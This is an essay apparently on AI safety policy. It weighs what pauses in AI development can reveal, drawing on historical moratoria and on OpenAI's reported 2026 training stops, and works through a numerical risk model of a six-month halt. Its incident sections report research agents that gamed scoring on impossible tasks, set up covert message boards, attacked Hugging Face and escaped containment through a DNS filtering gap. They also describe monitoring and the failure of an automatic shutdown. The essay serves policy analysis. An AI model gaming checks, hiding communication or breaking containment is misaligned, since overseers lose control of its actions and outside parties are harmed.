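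When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, it found out that some of its customers were attached to that model's particular personality, a kind of dependence that the company's performance tests did not measure. Usage figures would not have revealed it either, because someone who sends GPT-4o fifty messages a day may want good answers from any model or may want only that one, and the two look the same until the model is removed.

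But the protests don't show how common the attachment was, because people who didn't care had no reason to write, or whether it was good or bad for those who felt it. In Winner's terms, OpenAI disconnected GPT-4o but reconnected it too soon for anyone to see whether the distress would fade in a month or what those users would do with the freed time. They also had GPT-5 throughout, so they lost only one model rather than all access to AI.

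The withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models in 2026 had a different cause. The US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw them on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July. A customer who relied on one of them for important work learned whether an older model or a competitor's could replace it, which the customer had no reason to find out while the models were available.

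Few customers could have depended on them much, though. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5, its new model for general use, only on 9 June, so most people had three days to get used to it and could go back to whatever they had used the week before. Their productivity during those 19 days would therefore show little about how a longer absence of AI would affect them. Withdrawing a model so soon after its release disrupts few people, so a government learns little from it about how much people depend on the model.

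## What pauses on unfinished technologies have taught

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, ChatGPT and its other public services ran as usual, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 (*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练*, 2026). When OpenAI removed GPT-4o a year earlier, it learned within days that some customers were attached to that model. The training stop could not reveal this kind of attachment because it affected only models that customers had never used.

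Any halt to development leaves released systems running, so it does not reveal how much people depend on them. Nor can it reveal the effects that people fear most, such as losing control of an AI system, because the systems that would cause them do not yet exist.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time they do know, the rest of the economy has adapted to it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

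One of Collingridge's examples is a British royal commission that studied the motor car early in the twentieth century and worried most about the dust cars threw up from untarred roads. Parliament could still have shaped the car more or less as it liked, but nobody on the commission could have foreseen smog or suburbs. By the time everyone could see them, millions of people had bought houses they could reach only by car.

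A halt to development addresses one half of this dilemma by prolonging the period when the technology is easy to change, but it doesn't reveal what the effects will be. A withdrawal of the kind Winner proposed addresses the other half by revealing effects, but only after people have come to depend on the technology.

Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies whose faults they would notice quickly and could correct easily, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem. By that standard, a halt could be useful even if it revealed no future effects, as long as developers spent it making their systems easier to correct or stop.

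The dilemma is also less severe for effects that depend on the technology itself than for those that depend on how people respond to it. A laboratory can establish whether a modified bacterium can infect a mouse before anyone sells a product, but farmers have to use a company's seed before anyone can learn whether they will come to depend on the company. Much of what people fear from AI resembles the first case, since an agent can break out of its test environment before it has any customers.

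### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1975

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA, and to have bacteria copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in hamsters, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment.

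In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off just two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The voluntary halt lasted about seven months, until some 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed rules in June 1976.

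The halt produced hardly any new facts about the danger. At Asilomar the biologists had to estimate it from what they already knew, and they disagreed. Their best practical idea was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama then took about a year to develop a suitable strain.

Direct evidence about tumor viruses came later still, in 1979, when Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at the NIH published the results of their experiments. They worked under the strictest containment at Fort Detrick in Maryland, after a local resident sued to prevent the experiment and lost. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumors in mice, into *E. coli*, then fed the living bacteria to mice or injected mice with them. The mice did not become infected. Some forms of the purified DNA did infect mice when injected, but far less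 readily than the virus itself.

This experiment was of the kind that the 1974 letter had asked everyone to put off. If the halt had lasted until someone proved such work safe, it would have blocked the experiments needed to prove it. A ban on training powerful AI models "until they are safe" would have the same problem, unless it exempted some tightly controlled experiments that could show whether the models are safe.

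But the halt did help. It gave biologists a strong reason to come to Asilomar and reach agreement, because their own experiments were waiting on the result. It also kept those who followed it from running the riskiest experiments carelessly while nobody knew whether they were dangerous.

Nobody learned from the halt what genetic engineering would do to farming or medicine. The meeting's organizers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda, and most quarrels over modified crops began once companies had seeds to sell.

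### Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

In gain-of-function research on viruses, scientists change a virus so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, often to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. In 2011 laboratories in the Netherlands and Wisconsin alarmed many people by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

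In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It asked scientists who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects before paying for them.

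The government used the pause to commission a risk assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which finished it in 2016. Its analysts used published research, interviews and mathematical models to compare modified viruses with natural ones. They concluded that only a few kinds of modification would greatly increase the danger of a laboratory accident. They could not reliably estimate the absolute danger, partly because there was no good data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes.

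Marc Lipsitch of Harvard and Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins estimated in 2014 that one laboratory doing this work for a year had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. For ten laboratories over ten years, the chance comes to between 1% and nearly 10%. Ron Fouchier, who led the Dutch ferret experiments, thought the true figure was many orders of magnitude lower. Three years without the experiments couldn't settle the disagreement, because measuring an accident rate requires recording accidents in working laboratories.

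Gryphon's analysts could have written the same report while the experiments continued, so the best argument for the pause is that it prevented accidents and put pressure on officials to decide on rules.

The pause did show officials how much useful work their definition covered, because the scientists who had to stop complained. It caught about twenty projects, including work on mice for testing MERS treatments, and the NIH later let about half of them continue. A halt to "dangerous AI research" would probably also catch useful work unexpectedly, and a short trial of the definition might reveal this before a long halt depended on it.

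### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated over a permanent ban. They had no treaty and no inspectors, and each could restart when it liked. France, which had not agreed to stop, tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960.

Much of the research during the moratorium concerned detection. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides had proposed a network of about 170 listening posts on land. Data from American underground tests that autumn suggested that explosions would be harder to tell from earthquakes on seismographs than the experts had thought. Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. Researchers confirmed the principle with ordinary explosives in a Louisiana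 salt mine. The US government responded with a large seismology program, which set up about 120 standard stations around the world.

None of this work required a stop to testing, and some of it required nuclear explosions. The United States first measured how much a cavity muffles a nuclear explosion in 1966, when it set off a small bomb in a cavity left by an earlier one and recorded about a seventieth of the signal expected in solid rock. The moratorium motivated the work, because governments had little reason to pay for so many seismographs until they had a ban to verify.

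One finding did depend on stopping the tests. With little new radioactive debris entering the upper atmosphere, scientists could watch fallout decline and estimate how quickly the old debris came down, which fresh debris had obscured while the tests continued. Of everything learned from these early pauses, this comes closest to what Winner had in mind, and it was possible because fallout from bombs that governments had already exploded was in the soil and in children's milk.

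Weapons designers at Los Alamos also adapted, secretly carrying out about 35 experiments to check that a bomb would not go off in an accident. Each had a nuclear yield below that of a pound of high explosive. These broke the moratorium only if experiments that small counted as tests.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It exploded the first bomb on 1 September and more than fifty in little over two months, including the largest ever, at 50 megatons. A series like that takes more than a few days to organize, so the Soviet government must have prepared it while the talks went on. The United States held an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet one, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

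Seismographs can detect an explosion but not the preparations for one. Inspectors who verified an AI halt only by looking for large training runs would also miss the preparations. A company could assemble the data, write the code and reserve the chips without breaking any rule, then start training on the day the halt ended.

These pauses did little to help people predict how the technologies would affect society, but they left people better able to control the technologies, which is roughly what Collingridge recommended. Biologists had developed weakened bacteria and agreed on levels of containment, and seismologists were much more likely to detect a secret nuclear test. The tools were still limited, and the 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, largely because the two sides could not agree on inspections.

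### The attack that led OpenAI to stop

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 followed a failure that some of its staff had seen early signs of. In May and June, the company was training research models by reinforcement learning. This involved many agents that were supposed to work separately, often without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found they could use an internal service for storing software packages to leave one another notes and reach the internet. One team noticed some of this in late May.

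In early July the agents' activity crashed the service. Security staff closed some of the holes and rebuilt the service, which happened to delete the notes. The people leading the repair did not know about the message board, so they treated the problem as an ordinary security fault and let the tests restart. On 8 July, the day the company finished rebuilding, agents set up a new message board.

In the tests, agents had to break into software, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to fool the scoring program instead. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently hoping to learn how the scorer worked.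 Many recognized that the attack went beyond their task and took part anyway. Amodei cited this swarm in September as a reason to slow down.

OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and said publicly on 21 July that it was responsible. It later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

### What OpenAI stopped

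OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could resume.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced a broader slowdown. The company had a second worry by then, having concluded on 7 August that Astra, a model it was preparing, might be able to carry out cyberattacks at the level its safety rules called critical. A network failure led to the next stop, in September.

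| When | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research that could run code or reach the internet | Review of each piece of work |
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Time to strengthen research systems and extend monitoring |
| Still on hold on 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment from smaller runs |
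| Still on hold on 18 August | Much of the work on Astra and on cyberattacks | A tougher security standard |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Tested fixes and further simulated attacks |

None of these stopped all development at OpenAI. During the August slowdown, the company continued smaller training runs and gave safety research priority when it moved work to more secure systems. Stopping reinforcement learning also did not affect pretraining, so it may have delayed future models by less than two weeks.

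OpenAI used the pause to build better monitoring. Small detectors now examine a model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the staff then have another 30 minutes to confirm that the alarm is false, or they must pause the run. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the models.

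OpenAI also isolated its research systems more strictly and began applying its main alignment methods at more stages of training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

### The September failure

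On 20 September an agent training to answer research questions found another way out of containment. It exploited a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to send its question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the new monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

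OpenAI announced the stop on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. Work restarted after 11 days, with two independent barriers against the same escape. The company planned a new run with more alignment training instead of continuing the one in which the escape had happened, even though 北京商报 reports that the old run had already penalized such escapes.

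The faster detection in September is encouraging. In July, 11 days passed between the first post on the new message board and the alarm that exposed the attack. In September, detection took 15 minutes. The two events were very different, since the September agent had sent a question to a chatbot rather than broken into a company, so these times don't measure the benefit of the August pause exactly. The monitoring that OpenAI extended that summer evidently worked, but the containment failed despite weeks of effort to strengthen it.

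While the September stop was still in force, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported the end of live internet access in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its public release.

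The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarizes the November document in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In the document, OpenAI concedes that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Teams of its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers to find gaps before an agent in training does.

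### Where those lessons came from

OpenAI's investigators identified four patterns behind the July attack. Agents cheated to get higher scores, rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and took on goals from one another. The investigators learned this by reviewing records of the agents' actions and reasoning. They would have had the same records even if training had continued elsewhere in the company.

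METR's contribution also came from records. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, though they considered the agents often unreliable. A complete ban on using AI during the pause would have made their investigation far slower.

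As at Fort Detrick, the knowledge came from watching the dangerous thing happen, though nobody at OpenAI had planned the experiment. The pauses mattered instead because they kept more agents from exploiting the same weaknesses while staff worked out what had gone wrong, and because they freed people and computing power for repairs. The restart in early July shows the risk of resuming before a company understands a failure.

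### Winner's conditions, applied to development

Winner's method needs a system that people already use and have formed habits around. A halt to training does not meet this condition for the public. OpenAI came nearest to meeting it that summer with a model for very long tasks, which some of its staff had begun using. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this limited use exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so it paused access and built new tests from them. But here too, the use revealed the problem and the pause gave staff a chance to deal with it. Staff had probably not had the model long enough to miss it much during the pause.

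A disconnection must also be temporary, so that people can compare life before and after the technology returns. The September stop met this condition because it ended after 11 days, but a permanent ban would not.

Then somebody has to observe what happens, preferably with a record from before the pause for comparison. AI companies do this very well for models, because they can store everything a model does. They observe their own staff less well. OpenAI described what its agents did almost hour by hour, but its August account gives the effect on researchers only a phrase about cost and delay. Winner would have wanted to know what those researchers did all day, which of their old skills they still had, and whether they found any of the stopped work pointless.

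Finally, people must be free to rebuild differently, which is easier when a technology is unfinished. A city that learns something from a week without cars still has its roads and suburbs. OpenAI could move all frontier training offline within weeks because no customer had built a business on a research model's internet access. Collingridge would have expected this difference. But competition restricts that freedom, since a company that chooses a much slower design may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't.

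### Is an AI laboratory a system in use?

AI developers may be an exception to the rule that a halt to development disturbs nobody's habits, because they rely on AI themselves. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work in August. In that respect, an AI laboratory is much like the factories and agencies that Winner wanted to study, and AI has become a crucial link in it. If its managers switched that AI off for a month, they would be running a trial in Winner's sense.

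A trial might narrow METR's wide estimate of how much Anthropic's research has sped up. It would also show whether engineers can still find a fault in training code without AI, which they would need to do if a company had to stop using a model it no longer trusted. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model most responsible for the July attack, and it expects models to drive most of its security work soon. A company that depends on AI to monitor its AI should find out how much of that monitoring people could do during a planned trial rather than during an attack. Because a laboratory stores every change to its code, it would already have the baseline data that the Facebook researchers had to collect by survey.

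Someone could object, first, that this trial has little to do with a halt to development. A company can stop training models while its engineers keep using existing ones, or take away the engineers' assistants while it carries on training. A successful trial would support Winner's method, but a training halt would still not be an example of that method.

Most of the staff also did the same jobs without AI as recently as February, so they would probably recover their old routines quickly. By the time a company had analyzed the results, its use of AI would have changed again. That is a fair objection to a single trial, but it also gives companies a reason to start now, while they still employ people who remember how to do the work unaided.

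Safety is a more serious problem. Winner ruled out any experiment that would endanger people, and switching off AI monitors while frontier agents are running could endanger them. The company would have to stop the agents first, and staff could then practice on recordings of earlier runs. The company might also keep embarrassing results to itself, though having outside evaluators work there could reduce that risk.

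On balance the argument for the exception is sound, but it applies only to a stop that takes away the tools developers work with. From such a stop we could learn only about developers, who are few and unusually good at programming. OpenAI's September stop came fairly close, since it covered running the most capable models with tools as well as training them, but it was a poor trial. Staff could presumably still use released models, as customers could, and their output can't be compared with that of a normal two weeks because they spent the 11 days on emergency repairs.

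A company could run a better trial without a halt by choosing some teams at random, taking away their AI agents for a month, and comparing their work with that of the other teams and with their own past work. The first days would exaggerate how much AI had been contributing, as in the earlier example of the office that lost its software, so the last week would be the most informative.

### What a halt to development can reveal

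A halt is a good test of whether a stop order works. On 20 September, OpenAI discovered that its existing automatic shutdown did not work. Under the rule announced in August, a person should have paused the run within half an hour of the alarm unless the alarm was clearly false, but the run continued for more than two hours past that limit. OpenAI has since described, in *Control Room*, a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system doesn't depend on researchers building a stop function into each experiment, and it also stops the models if it fails.

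Agents can do much more in two and a half hours than in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop, so slow decisions could still cause most of the delay. Regular drills would measure both the time to decide and the time to stop, at little expense. They wouldn't show whether a government could stop several companies at once, which requires legal authority and inspectors as well as software.

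A halt by one company also shows how its rivals and its government respond. In August Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its risk report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. After the September stop, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon, although he had agreed that week with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers. 北京商报 writes, without giving a source, that Anthropic had paused some nonessential training after its own models escaped from tests.

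These reactions are weak evidence of how rivals would respond to a longer halt. OpenAI announced the September stop five days after it began and resumed six days later, which left its rivals hardly any time to join. They may also have seen it as a repair to one company's faulty systems rather than an invitation to stop too. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rival would join a serious halt, and that a rival willing to do so would still ignore a stop this short nine times out of ten. If the rival ignores the short stop, the chance that it would join a serious halt falls only to about 18%. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone its next training run is equally hard to interpret, because Amodei had reasons for it that did not depend on OpenAI's example.

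Finally, a halt gives people time to find what they have been overlooking. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. When investigators later applied better monitoring to old records, they found that complex cheating and unauthorized messages had both become more common over a training run that contributed to the model behind the attack. Nobody had acted on this during the run. The tests were faulty too. Before the attack, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Someone with a few free weeks might have checked those tasks and removed the impossible ones before thousands of agents started working on them.

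## Weighing one proposed halt with numbers

Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI agree that from 1 January to 1 July 2027, neither will start a training run larger than the largest it has already finished. The limit covers both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Both companies continue their research, smaller runs, releases and services, and no other developer has joined the agreement. Would this halt make a catastrophe more or less likely?

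The few published calculations of this kind don't all count the same things. *Pausing AI is positive expected value*, a forum post, adds up dollar values for good and bad futures. It assigns −$10¹⁸ to a future in which AI goes wrong and a far larger positive value to a good one. With numbers this large, the result depends more on the choice of exponents than on anything people know about halts. *The AI dilemma* summarizes a model by the economist Charles Jones, in which society decides in advance how long to run a powerful AI that carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. In the model, nobody learns anything along the way, so it can't be used to value what a halt might reveal.

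In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers a more useful model, in which a lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Gan measures safety research by how much it reduces the danger of every later model. Ordinary effort reduces that danger by 8.3% a month. Gan fitted this figure to an example rather than measuring it. In the example, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, limits on each company's risk cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%.

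### The inputs

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the two companies' chips | 2.5-fold a year | Sourced: Epoch AI's rate for world chip sales |
| Normal growth of the largest runs | 5-fold a year | Sourced: Epoch AI |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold a year | Sourced: within the range of published estimates |
| Lead over the nearest rival | 3 months | Assumed, from Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart |
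| Chance that one of the two builds dangerous AI first | 75%, minus 10 points per month of lead lost | Assumed |
| Risk of catastrophe if one of them is first, without a halt | 20% | Assumed |
| Risk of catastrophe if a rival is first | 25% | Assumed |
| Later danger that a month of ordinary safety research removes | 8.3% | Sourced: Gan, fitted to other people's judgments |
| Safety research's share of compute | 5%, rising to 15% during the halt | 5% from Gan's scenario, 15% assumed |
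| Extra risk from the jump when the halt ends | 1 percentage point | Assumed |

The two estimates of catastrophe risk are the weakest inputs. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley reports that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of disaster at around 15% to 25%, and 20% is the middle of that range. The rival's figure is only five points higher because the nearest rival is probably Google rather than a reckless newcomer.

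### Six months without the largest runs

If the companies' chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, they will have 1.6 times as many chips in July as in January, and they can use them in a single training run as soon as the limit ends.

Their algorithms improve 1.7-fold in the same period. Because this is a cap and not a complete stop, few untried methods accumulate. Effective compute therefore grows 1.7-fold during the halt and another 1.6-fold when it ends, for a total of 2.7-fold, compared with 3.9-fold without the halt. In terms of time, the companies make 2.4 months of normal progress during the six months, regain two months when the limit ends, and finish a month and a half behind schedule. Capping all the compute a company uses for research and development would slow them more. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends this broader cap, with a limit on single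 training runs only as a backstop.

Google, meanwhile, makes six months of progress. By the end of June it has gone from three months behind to two or three weeks ahead. It would probably stay ahead for part of the summer, because the first big run after the halt also takes time. Once the two companies have used their waiting chips, they lead again by a month and a half. The two companies' chance of being first to build dangerous AI falls from 75% to 60%.

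China is less likely to overtake the two companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if all American development halted, because much of its progress comes from copying. In this case China could still copy Google. But even if the lead is six months and China never slows down, the two companies would be more than two months ahead at the end of June.

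The benefit comes from safety work. In Gan's model, S units of safety knowledge multiply all later danger by e^(−S), and ordinary research adds 0.086 units a month. If safety research gets three times its usual share of compute, it does not learn three times as fast. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and that the other half has diminishing returns, so the monthly gain is

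0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √3) ≈ 0.118

Over six months the extra effort adds 0.19 units. The month and a half of delay adds another 0.13, because researchers have that much longer before models reach a given level of capability. Together these multiply later danger by e^(−0.32), or 0.73. The companies' risk falls from 20% to 15%, and the jump at the end then raises it to 16%.

If the world's risk depends on who gets there first, the result is

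no halt: 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 25% = 21.3%

halt: 0.60 × 16% + 0.40 × 25% = 19.6%

The halt is better by 1.7 percentage points. That is a small margin considering how many of the inputs are assumptions.

The calculation ignores one danger of waiting, which is that models already in use could cause a catastrophe in the meantime. Gan shows that a month's pause reduces total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in that month, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of standing still. A 20% risk corresponds to an A of 0.22, so with ordinary safety research the left side is 0.019. Waiting therefore helps as long as existing models have less than about a 1.9% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, so this condition probably holds today. It might not hold for much stronger models.

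### The value of a test

In the scenario so far, the companies restart on 1 July whatever they have found. Suppose they also use the six months to find out whether their current safety methods will hold for the next generation of models. That generation doesn't exist yet, so they can't test the methods on it. But researchers could take methods tuned on an older model, apply them unchanged to the newest one, and see whether they still catch faults that another team has planted there. If the methods fail on the newest model, current methods may well fail on the next generation too.

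In July the companies can restart, or wait another year and repair their methods. Assume an 80% chance that the methods will hold. If the companies restart and are first, their risk is 5% if the methods hold and 60% if they fail, which averages 16% as before. The rival uses similar methods, so its risk is 15% if they hold and 65% if they fail. Another year of repairs can reduce the companies' 60% to 20%, but their chance of being first falls to 30%. The table gives the resulting risk to the world.

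| Choice in July | Methods hold (80%) | Methods fail (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 9.0% | 62.0% | 19.6% |
| Wait another year | 12.0% | 51.5% | 19.9% |

Without a test the companies should restart, though only just. The value of information is how much better they can expect to do by learning something before they choose:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after learning − expected value of the best choice made now

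Here the value of a choice is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is 80.4% for restarting now. Assume that the test raises an alarm for 80% of failing methods and, by mistake, for 10% of sound ones. It will then raise an alarm 24% of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the methods are failing rises from 20% to 67%, and the companies should wait, which leaves a risk of 38.3%. After a clear result the chance of failure drops to 5%, and they should restart, with a risk of 11.8%. The average risk is

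0.24 × 38.3% + 0.76 × 11.8% = 18.2%

so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 81.8%, and the test is worth 1.4 percentage points. That is nearly as much as the rest of the halt achieves. A perfect test would be worth 2.1 points. Even perfect knowledge has limited value here because the rival keeps going. If the methods fail, the companies can protect people from their own models by waiting, but not from Google's.

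The companies could also run this test without halting. The halt makes the result more useful because they get it before they start training the next generation, while they can still act on it easily. If the test takes two weeks, they don't need to halt for six months to run it.

### When the answer is worth nothing

With these figures, waiting is better if the chance of failure is above 22%. A test has value only if some possible result would move the companies' estimate of that chance from one side of 22% to the other.

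A poor test might raise an alarm for 50% of failing methods and 45% of sound ones. An alarm would then increase the chance of failure from 20% to only 21.7%, so the companies should restart anyway. They would have learned something true about their methods, but the information would have no value for this decision because it wouldn't change what they should do.

The better test can also be worthless if people are already confident. Those who think the chance of failure is below about 3% won't wait even if the test raises an alarm, and those who think it is above 56% won't restart even if it raises none. People who are nearly certain about alignment, in either direction, should therefore expect little from a halt meant mainly to settle the question, though they might still want it for the extra safety work.

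The value also falls to zero if the companies have promised investors that they will restart on 1 July whatever happens, because even excellent findings would not affect the decision. The findings have to be able to change that decision in either direction. Carlsmith accepts that further evidence about alignment could make the case against a particular halt stronger than the case for it.

### Where the verdict flips

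The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the test out.

| Input | Value used | The halt does harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if a rival is first | 25% | It is above 36% |
| Later danger that a month of safety research removes | 8.3% | It is below about 3.5% |
| Safety research's share of compute during the halt | 15% | It stays at 5% or falls |
| Chance of being first lost per month of lead | 10 points | It is above 22 points |
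| Extra risk from the jump | 1 point | It is above 3.8 points |

The third row is the most useful to anyone designing a halt. If the companies slow their training but put no more effort into safety, the lost lead and the jump roughly cancel the small benefit of the extra time. Anthropic did move people when it delayed its next pretraining run. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects that included alignment.

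The overhang matters less than the debate suggests. If the companies could use none of the waiting chips, they would end up 3.6 months behind schedule instead of 1.5. They would be less likely to be first, but they would have more time for safety work and there would be no jump. The halt would still reduce the risk by about one point.

The rival's risk matters much more. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* summarizes and disputes an argument by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht that the most likely pause would be unilateral and worse than no pause. In this example, Leicht would be right if the rival's risk were above 36%. RogerDearnaley's illustrative figures for racing are a 20% risk for the careful company and 40% for anyone else, so the rival's risk is above that threshold. Including the test raises the threshold to about 39%, so Leicht would still be right at a 40% risk.

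Nobody knows how productive safety research is, and it could easily fall on the wrong side of its threshold. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose doubts that safety research can flourish without capability research. That doubt applies less to this halt, which leaves most capability research alone, but it is still a good reason not to treat 8.3% as a safe guess.

The companies can also reduce the risk further by publishing what they find. If Google adopted all the additional safety findings from the halt, its risk would fall from 25% to about 21%, and the halt would reduce the world's risk by 3.2 points instead of 1.7. A company that kept its findings secret to protect its lead would give up almost half of that reduction.

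Timing is harder to vary because it changes several inputs together. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause" right before dangerous AI, for much the same reason as Bostrom's late pause. Gan tested a similar idea with a 12-month pause during an 18-month period of rapid progress. Pausing at the beginning was best when the productivity of safety research stayed constant, and even when it tripled by the end. A later start was better only if half of the early knowledge also became useless for stronger models. The best start was then about nine months in, and it reduced the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. Waiting for better models therefore helps only slightly in Gan's scenario, and a company that waits too long gets nothing. With ordinary safety research, an extra month of pause starts to add risk just before the sixteenth month.

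### If others are asked to stop too

The two companies could make the halt conditional, resuming after two months unless Google joined. With the original inputs this would be a mistake, because if Google refused, the world's risk would be 20.5% after the shortened halt, compared with 19.6% if the two companies halted for the full six months without Google.

The condition helps if the rival is more dangerous. If the rival's risk is 40%, the world's risk without a halt is 25%. Halting alone for six months raises that to 25.6%, while a halt that the companies call off after two months leaves it at 25%. If the rival joins for six months and shares in the safety work, the risk falls to 20%. With a 20% chance that it joins, the conditional halt reduces the expected risk by one point and the unconditional halt by half a point. The condition is worth having only if the rival would do a good deal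 of harm by winning.

In a verified joint halt, every frontier developer stops, including those in China, and they share their safety findings. The two companies keep their lead. With the original inputs, a six-month joint halt reduces the world's risk from 21.3% to 17%.

The best choice in July is now different because the companies can wait without losing the lead. Waiting still has drawbacks, since patients and customers get better AI later, more chips accumulate, and the agreement may collapse. We count these drawbacks together as three points of risk and assume that a year of repairs helps every developer as much as it helps the leaders.

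| Rule for ending the joint halt | Risk, including the cost of waiting |
|---|---|
| Restart after six months | 17.0% |
| Wait another year in any case | 12.3% |
| Restart after a clear test, otherwise wait | 11.5% |

The test adds about 0.7 points, less than before, because waiting is already a good choice and the test only shows when waiting is unnecessary. But if governments got every developer to stop and then let the agreement expire on a fixed date with the question unanswered, they would lose more than half of what the halt could have achieved.

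Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that Amodei supports a pause only if it is a verifiable global freeze that includes China. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes him as saying that the chances are "very low" but "we should try". On these figures he is right to try. If the chance of a joint halt is 5%, attempting to negotiate one lowers expected risk by about half a point, provided the attempt itself does little harm. The two governments have made a small start. Amodei mentions a hotline between them for reporting AI incidents, though it doesn't let anyone inspect a data center.

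### What makes a halt informative

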